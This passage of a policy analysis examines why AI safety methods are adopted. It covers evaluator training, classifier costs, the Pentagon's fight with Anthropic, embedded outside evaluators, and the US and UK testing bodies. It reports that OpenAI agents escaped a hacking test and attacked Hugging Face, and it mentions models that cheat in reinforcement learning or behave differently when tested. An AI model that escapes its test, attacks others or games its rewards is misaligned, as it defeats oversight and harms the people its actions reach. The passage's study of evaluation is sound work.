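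People also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano has worked in all three. He led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, ran the centre where METR began, and later joined the US AI Safety Institute. Such moves spread scarce skills, but they also mean an evaluator may be assessing former colleagues or a future employer.

If the donors whom Bak-Coleman linked to many evaluators also fund fellowships, they influence both which newcomers get trained and which jobs are open to them afterwards.

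### Whether the training has an ideology of its own

Critics of the field can argue that its training teaches a belief as well as a skill. A newcomer might spend a summer with mentors who expect AI to seek power, then take a job with an evaluator whose donors expect the same. That person may then interpret a model's odd behaviour in a test as an attempt to gain power, when a software engineer would think it was a bug.

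The gap between safety researchers and other respondents in Field's survey is consistent with fellowships changing people's views, but also with worried people choosing to work on safety. The short texts changed few minds, which is slight evidence against rapid conversion, though they took under five minutes to read and a fellowship lasts much longer. Surveying applicants before and after a fellowship, including those who were rejected, would help separate the two explanations.

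American medicine has had a political leaning too, despite its licences and examinations. *Physician activism in American politics* reports that among practising doctors registered to vote in Florida, 58% of 1960 graduates were Republicans and 24% Democrats. Among 2012 graduates, 24% were Republicans and 41% Democrats. The leaning also varies with sex and specialty, which suggests it depends heavily on who enters each part of the profession.

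Professional bodies can have a political slant. *Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations* used the language model GPT-4 to classify 1,592 statements by six American medical organisations. The model rated a third of them as politically slanted, and 97.5% of those as liberal or probably liberal. These ratings may reflect GPT-4's own slant, and they cover statements on public policy rather than clinical judgements.

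A shared leaning does not have to distort technical work. The lawyers in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues were more egalitarian than the public, yet their rulings did not depend on whether the defendants were helping migrants or building a fence. But the researchers could check this only because the lawyers' values varied and the defendants' identity was assigned at random. An evaluation team whose members all expect catastrophe is unlikely to notice an error that fits that expectation.

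Defenders of the field reply that it is small and has few other sources of skilled people. This argument is most convincing for new problems, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. It is less convincing for tests of hacking or knowledge of pathogens, because security professionals and biologists have relevant training from outside the field. In Field's survey, safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other respondents with some standard ideas in machine learning, so outsiders could add skill as well as independence.

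### Which conditions the field meets

Safety evaluators get good feedback on some tasks. A red teamer learns within minutes whether an attack has worked, and a developer can count how many dangerous requests a blocking classifier missed. But if an evaluator judges that a model could not help someone build a biological weapon, useful feedback might come only after a disaster. Training therefore probably protects evaluators' judgement better when they score an attack than when they estimate a remote danger.

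The field mostly lacks settled standards, since benchmarks presented as measuring the same kind of safety often rank models differently. Evaluators also have no general licence that they could lose for careless work. The Covid-19 study suggests that licensing alone would not be enough, but a licensing body could at least require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and learn a common set of methods.

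Evaluators publish some of their methods and results, which lets colleagues find mistakes, but this scrutiny is weaker than it could be. Many of the people best able to find mistakes share employers, donors or friends with the evaluators, as critics of METR pointed out. The tests also often depend on access that only the developer can grant, so an outside expert may be unable to repeat them.

Evaluators could remove their own names, and those of the developer and the method's sponsor, before specialists judge how strong a result is. Levin and colleagues took a similar precaution in their experiment by replacing "ivermectin" with "GL-22". Reviewers in a small field might still guess who did the work, but outside experts would find that harder.

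## Money, law and incidents as reasons for adoption

An employer may reject a safety method that its specialists rate highly, because the people who approve it also consider costs, contracts and lawsuits. Such incentives can explain adoption without politics. A developer may install a blocking classifier because it is cheap and makes lawsuits less likely, whichever party favours it. But politics can also act through incentives, as when an administration cancels the contract of a developer it dislikes. One test is whether the incentive would exist if another political camp had backed the method.

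### Techniques that help to sell the product

Preference training would have been worth adopting for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that raters preferred a preference-trained model's answers about 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without that training. They even preferred the answers of a preference-trained model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. When answers were supposed to come only from a supplied text, the preference-trained models invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, though it did little to reduce bias. Because developers had commercial reasons to adopt preference training, its popularity is weak evidence that they will pay for safety.

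Blocking classifiers have more obvious drawbacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers raised the computing cost of running a model by 23.7% and increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models and handles 10 million requests a day would spend an extra $237 million a year and refuse 38,000 more requests a day.

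The company's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that reduced both refusals and computing. A check that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. By the developer's own measurements, the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 5,000 requests a day in the example, and needed about a fortieth of the computing of the baseline classifier. If these figures are right, more companies might have adopted classifiers in 2026 than in 2025 even if the politics had not changed.

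Competition can also lead a company to drop a safety commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities, and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone loses customers, and the public gains little protection if its rivals carry on. This reasoning applies whichever party supports pauses. It also fits Dario Amodei's call in September for developers to coordinate, since an agreement would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. But Anthropic was also under political pressure from the Pentagon in the month it rewrote the policy, so competition may not have been its only reason.

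### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

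In February 2026 Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Hegseth's request to remove the limits. On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to bar the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dispute also led to a government-wide ban on the company, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

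The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe, the department told the court that Claude had declined some questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had attacked the push for AI safety on Fox News, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic also prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. He asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers", in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are broader than the two at the centre of the failed talks.

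Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety and using a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers against an American company. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had since resolved the problems behind Claude's refusals.

A usage restriction is a safety technique. The Pentagon feared that this one would take effect when commanders did not want it to, but did not claim that it failed to prevent harm. That is an objection to the method's purpose, so it need not be partisan. Showing that politics played a separate part would require evidence that officials were also punishing the company for its views, and two courts disagreed about whether they were.

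### What the courts decided

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon had used | A military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
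| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the wording of the laws can explain why the results differed. Congress wrote the military purchasing law more narrowly, and the appeals court distinguished the San Francisco ruling instead of rejecting it. The courts also disagreed about motive, which the wording cannot explain because both cases drew on the same facts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had acted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, but the appeals court found no connection between the Pentagon's order and the company's safety advocacy.

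President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. But a Republican president also appointed the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the broader law required malicious intent too. Four judges are too few to show whether politics influenced the rulings.

Whatever the motive, the government's decision gave other adopters a financial reason to drop Claude. The Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products, and a contractor that used Claude would have had to drop it to comply, without any new test of its safety. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's own estimate that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

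Other developers may now hesitate to restrict the use of their models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let the government exclude any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer might therefore leave a restriction out of its contracts even if it thought the restriction was effective.

Federal purchasing terms could have the same effect without targeting any one company. FedScoop reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, had drafted a clause requiring AI contractors to allow "any lawful Government purpose". Enforcing such a clause against every supplier would suggest that the government objects to the restrictions themselves, but the political explanation would be more plausible if it tolerated the same restrictions from a company it likes.

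Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the pressure, and still raised $81.3 billion when it joined the stock market on 19 November. The Pentagon did not avoid Claude completely. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In May Michael called the company's Mythos model, which is good at finding and fixing security flaws, "a separate national security moment". Officials may overlook a political dispute when they badly need the product.

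By late November the elections had not changed the Pentagon's position. The San Francisco court's injunction remained in place, but so did the exclusion that the Washington court had upheld. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing the company's statements about the dangers of AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration also opposed it, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive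 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The incident gave supporters of outside auditing a new argument about when audits should happen.

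Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a non-government evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also argued that some risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model inside the company. It therefore called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with similar access to employees. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but outsiders can check its argument about timing.

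On 12 September Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement, signed at the end of the month, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Trump administration had spent much of September attacking effective altruism, so it was evidently willing to back outside evaluation while opposing the movement behind many evaluators.

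The companies then had to agree on terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work inside the company. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

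| Evaluator and developer | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
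| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, checking whether models work against their developers' intentions | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
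| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' inner workings to find faults during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task so that it makes similar attempts more often. This can also teach the model to cheat, which is one reason to examine the training run as well as the finished model.

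OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, according to critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, accused the company of quietly retreating from its promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

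Apollo's terms give its findings some protection. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz is less impressed by Goodfire's role, which he thinks looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

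The accord established outside evaluation in writing, and METR began doing it in practice when it arrived at Anthropic. The harder stages of adoption are publishing unwelcome results and changing a release because of them. Even an evaluator with full access to a training run would not make the model safer if the developer ignored its report.

### Evidence, party or incident

Measured performance cannot explain the pledges, because nobody had compared embedded evaluators with ordinary outside testers on the same models. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the closest thing to a trial. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that the agents had much worse judgement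 than human researchers. Their experience supports longer visits, but it does not show how many problems an embedded team would find.

The attack exposed a failure that final tests could not catch, so the companies had a good theoretical reason to change the timing of outside tests. In that sense they may have responded to evidence, but this is different from choosing the method that performs best in trials. An incident can convince developers that they need some kind of inspection, but it does not show whether six people for four months is enough.

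Party control explains the timing less well. The Democrats made their House gains in November, but Altman made his promise in September and the companies were negotiating terms by mid-October. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, ten days after the election, and the new Congress does not sit until January. The companies may have acted early because they expected a stricter Congress, in which case party politics influenced them before any seats changed hands. Their public statements do not establish that this was their reason.

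Legal pressure also increased after the election. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit came too late to have prompted the negotiations, but the threat of such suits gives any developer a reason to have outsiders check its work. An opponent might dismiss the suit as partisan because Bonta is a Democrat, but a developer would still have to answer it in court.

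State legislators were already interested in auditing before the attack. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their models. AB 1405, introduced the same year, required AI auditors to register with the state. Democrats sponsored both bills, but the defence in SB 813 would have appealed to companies whatever their politics because it offered lower legal costs. It might also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier, so the quality of the audits would have depended on who supervised the certifiers.

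OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House accord. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had forced it to do anything. Both could be true, because the accord carries no legal penalty but a company may not want to break a public promise to the president. However, the accord cannot explain the original pledges, which Amodei and Altman made more than two weeks before it.

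METR's political label did not keep it out of Anthropic or OpenAI. Conservative critics attacked it in mid-September, but Anthropic still admitted METR in October and OpenAI chose it in November. Familiarity probably helped, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. American cities were likewise more likely to keep using a successful nudge if it improved a letter they already sent. But the two developers are not typical adopters, because they know METR's work well and have little reason to rely on a newspaper's description of its staff. A federal agency choosing an evaluator might give the label more weight.

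The attack best explains why the companies acted in 2026, although its effect is hard to separate from those of Amodei's essay and the political pressure that followed. Comparing similar developers with and without a serious incident would help, but there are too few leading developers to do this reliably.

### Cost and public attention across eleven measures

A small exercise in *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cost and public attention can predict which AI rules governments adopt. *GPS-BENCH* scored eleven real measures by how much they would cost industry and how much the public worried about the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the poll-based scores for public attention were about 0.85 for deepfakes and misinformation, 0.80 for scams, 0.56 for job losses and 0.55 for bias.

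Governments adopted all three measures that combined low cost with high public attention. They rejected four of the five that experts favoured but that had high costs and low public attention. One region adopted the fifth, a set of binding transparency rules for general-purpose AI, which the researchers attributed to the region's strong regulatory culture. Across all eleven measures, average public attention was 0.68 for those adopted and 0.47 for the rest.

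The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Governments adopted four of the eight measures in those two groups, and a random choice of four would have included all three cheap and popular ones about 7% of the time. Other researchers might also have chosen different measures or scored their costs differently. Le and colleagues include the exercise as a record of earlier work, not as a result of their paper.

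If the pattern is real, less effective measures can be adopted ahead of more effective ones even when none of them has a political label. For example, a cheap ban on deepfakes may pass because voters worry about deepfakes, while an expensive licence for advanced models may fail even if it would prevent more harm. In a related exercise, the researchers rated voluntary commitments as easy to adopt but weak because nobody enforces them. The White House accord also fits this description.

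The exercise did not record who sponsored each measure or whether it had a partisan reputation, so it cannot show how much politics affects adoption beyond the effects of cost and public attention. Politics may also have influenced both scores, because leaders can draw attention to a problem and industry groups can exaggerate the cost of a rule they oppose. A larger study would need to measure public attention before party leaders took sides, and use cost estimates from people with no stake in the outcome.

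## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

The US government tests advanced AI models through a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The centre has had three names in three years. President Biden's administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

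Officials changed the centre's vocabulary, directors and publications at different times, which makes it easier to see how each change affected adoption:

| Stage | In 2024 | By November 2026 | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate wording | "Safe" and "trustworthy" AI | "Standards", "innovation" and "super intelligence" | Testing and evaluation as stated tasks |
| Tests run | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Tests of new models, according to insiders |
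| Results published | Centre free to publish | No public reports since June 2026 | Internal evaluations and work with other agencies |
| Results acted on | Developers free to ignore findings | A role in the White House's secret review framework, but apparently little influence on a major decision | No legal duty for anyone to act on findings |

### The change of vocabulary

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST also said the tests would build on the "Biden-Harris administration's Executive Order on AI", which publicly tied the tests to a Democratic president.

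When Trump revoked that order in January 2025, the institute survived but its future looked doubtful. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the government would soon dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people still on probation, typically those in their first year, which included most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. The NIST staff who ran a subsidy programme for semiconductor factories were also at risk. Dismissing recent hires would hit any new office hard, so the plan is weak evidence of hostility to safety testing.

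The March 2025 agreement is stronger evidence. NIST sent it to the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on how to measure AI safety. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST told the institute's partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination related to gender, race, age or economic inequality.

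Party hostility explains the deletions better than the alternatives. The deleted phrases contained no secrets, and Trump had signed an order in January against "ideological bias" in AI. Officials also deleted "AI safety", a phrase that covered tests for weapons knowledge and hacking as well as fairness work. They might sincerely have objected, as a matter of values, to a government laboratory looking for differences between demographic groups, but that objection could not explain deleting "AI safety".

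The institute became CAISI later that year. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards, so the new name partly reflected a real preference for standards over regulation. Dropping the Biden administration's vocabulary may also have protected the centre, although Lutnick's support might have been enough to protect it without a new name.

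The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including ones for testing and evaluation, chemical and biological security, and the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. Bias was therefore still a topic a year after NIST deleted "AI fairness". The National quoted NIST as saying that the consortium would continue some of its previous work while concentrating on innovation and adoption. However, NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements, even as membership grew from about 200 to about 280. The task groups show formal adoption of testing, but outsiders can't tell how much testing the members do.

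The centre's third name came from a government-wide order that had little to do with the centre itself. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he thought AI had a branding problem. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* reports that NASA also had to relabel its websites and documents, and that the order kept the government's existing definition of AI. By the next day NIST had changed the title of its main AI web page to *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed testing and evaluation as part of NIST's work.

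### A dismissed director and a deleted announcement

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic as a supplier the month before. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that some officials also linked his removal to the feud with Anthropic. This supports Transformer's account, which readers might otherwise suspect of sympathy for Burns because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that critics of METR had tied to effective altruism.

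These are the impressions of mostly anonymous officials, and the White House may have had other reasons. Still, hostility to one company fits the facts better than hostility to testing, because the administration soon appointed another director, Chris Fall, and CAISI kept testing models. Burns's past work at Anthropic was a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but the government could have excluded him from decisions about the company instead of dismissing him.

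In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Musk's companies had stayed out of the consortium under Biden, so the centre was gaining partners under a Republican president. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on reviewing new models, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

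The announcement was probably deleted because the White House wanted to settle who would run the reviews before CAISI publicised its own arrangements. Hostility to Anthropic cannot explain the deletion, because Anthropic was not one of the three companies. Hostility to government testing is also an unlikely explanation, since the order Trump signed in early June asked developers to submit their models for review. Deleting an announcement does not cancel the agreements behind it, and two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its tests and research continued.

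Fall left in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A small technical office can struggle to recruit staff or negotiate with developers when its leaders change this often, even if none of the changes had a partisan cause.

### The halt to public reports

Doubts about what the government was willing to publish began before the halt in 2026. In August 2025 Wired reported that NIST had not published a report on a red-teaming exercise. NIST had finished the work shortly before Trump returned to office. Someone in the new administration may have suppressed the report, but officials may also have hesitated to publish work that the incoming president might dislike.

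In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Trump's new order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. Its published assessments had covered models' capabilities and relative performance, and as a civilian body it could share its findings with outside researchers.

National security is a serious explanation for the halt in publication, because Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and a detailed account of how it did so might help criminals. But CAISI could have limited that risk without a complete halt, by publishing overall scores without the methods or by waiting until developers had fixed the flaws. The halt has also outlasted its original reason. An administration official reportedly said the voluntary review framework was complete by 1 August, but AP's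 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that CAISI had still not resumed publication.

Rivalry between offices probably contributed to the halt. The June order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross wanted more control. A White House national security memo published around the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI. This is consistent with the security explanation, because an official can sincerely worry about leaks and also want a larger role.

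Industry pressure is harder to assess because it came from both directions. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers and had publicly asked for more resources for the centre. David Sacks and other White House advisers on AI warned that excessive testing by any agency would slow the release of new models. That is an argument against long reviews, though, and halting publication does not shorten them. Some critics quoted by AP worry that officials could mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. The halt would make that easier, but OpenAI's lobbying suggests that at least one large developer did not ask for it.

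Party hostility is the weakest explanation for the halt in CAISI's reports, because CAISI had published assessments for months under Trump, using the name his administration had chosen. The halt still keeps evidence from adopters, as partisan suppression would, and other researchers cannot check how good CAISI's tests were. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

### The lawsuit over the review framework

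The rules for reviewing new models are also secret. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, requested them in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that advanced models need rigorous testing, but that nobody outside the executive branch can see how officials decide which models to approve. He also accuses the administration of using its regulatory powers to reward and punish companies.

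On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement reached with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small outlet's summary of the government's letter and index, describes three kinds of record:

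| Record | Number and length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 1 record, 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 1 record, 7 pages | Confidential advice |
| Messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 28 records, 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

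The case for secrecy differs between the records. The messages about partners draw on companies' customer lists, which businesses normally keep private. The framework might describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But the framework might also contain ordinary procedural rules, such as how long a review lasts. Only someone who has read it, such as a judge, can tell whether the government could safely release part of it.

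Without the framework, outsiders cannot check for political favouritism. Suppose two models score equally well on a hacking test, but officials release one within a week and delay the other for two months. The delay could reflect a difference in the companies' safeguards or the administration's dislike of one company. Published criteria would help outsiders tell which explanation is right, particularly if CAISI also published the scores.

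### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Officials can collect good test results and then decide without using them. Before Fall's resignation, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

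The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico did not name Fall among the officials in the early discussions, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

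That account makes it plausible that the tests had little effect but does not prove it, because knowing who took part in a discussion does not tell us what information they used. CAISI's results could have reached the White House through the Commerce Department, or they could have supported a decision that officials would have made anyway. The strongest sign of influence would be a decision that changed after a test result did, for example if officials restored access because a second test showed that Anthropic had fixed a flaw. The reporting instead attributes the moves towards restoring access to pressure from Bessent and Wiles.

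Hostility to Anthropic may have made the restrictions harsher, but it probably wasn't the only cause. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the government. Concern about powerful hacking abilities could explain both decisions. Export controls are stronger than a delay, and that difference might reflect either the models' abilities or the companies' politics. CAISI's unpublished results could help to determine which.

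The White House, like the American cities that tested nudges, may have responded so little to evidence that a political label could hardly have reduced its response further. But CAISI's problem seems to have been a lack of authority, rather than the lack of a routine that mainly held back the cities. Neither federal officials nor developers had a legal duty to act on its advice.

### Closer to the White House

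Bringing CAISI closer to the White House could make officials more likely to use its results. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

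Two former government officials told AP in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is strongest in a case like Mythos and Fable, where most of the people who made the decision were outside CAISI's chain of command. An adviser who works near the president's staff can explain a test result to them before they decide.

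The same closeness gives political officials more opportunities to influence what the centre reports. A director who serves only four days has little power to resist a request to soften a finding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the tests most relevant to security policy would gain influence and other evaluations would get less attention.

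Congress could give CAISI authority and money without putting it under closer White House control. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some legislators wanted more, but a House procedural rule capped funding at that amount. A separate draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. It stalled mainly because most Democrats thought its limits on state AI laws were too broad. Neither that disagreement nor the House rule was a partisan objection to testing.

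More money would not solve the technical problems. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told AP that older methods check only an agent's final result. Such a test would miss a serious mistake that an agent made while booking the correct flight. CAISI could therefore gain influence while using weak tests. Publishing its methods would let other researchers look for these faults.

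The centre's position does not appear to have changed publicly since AP's report of 8 November. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend policies on matters including standards and how companies report security breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations are due in early 2027, shortly after Democrats take control of Congress. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that the White House also appears to be sidelining CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, in a major AI security project. If so, the White House wants control of more than CAISI and is not just reacting to the word "safety".

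### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's testing body (UK AISI) also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias and disinformation. NIST made similar deletions the next month.

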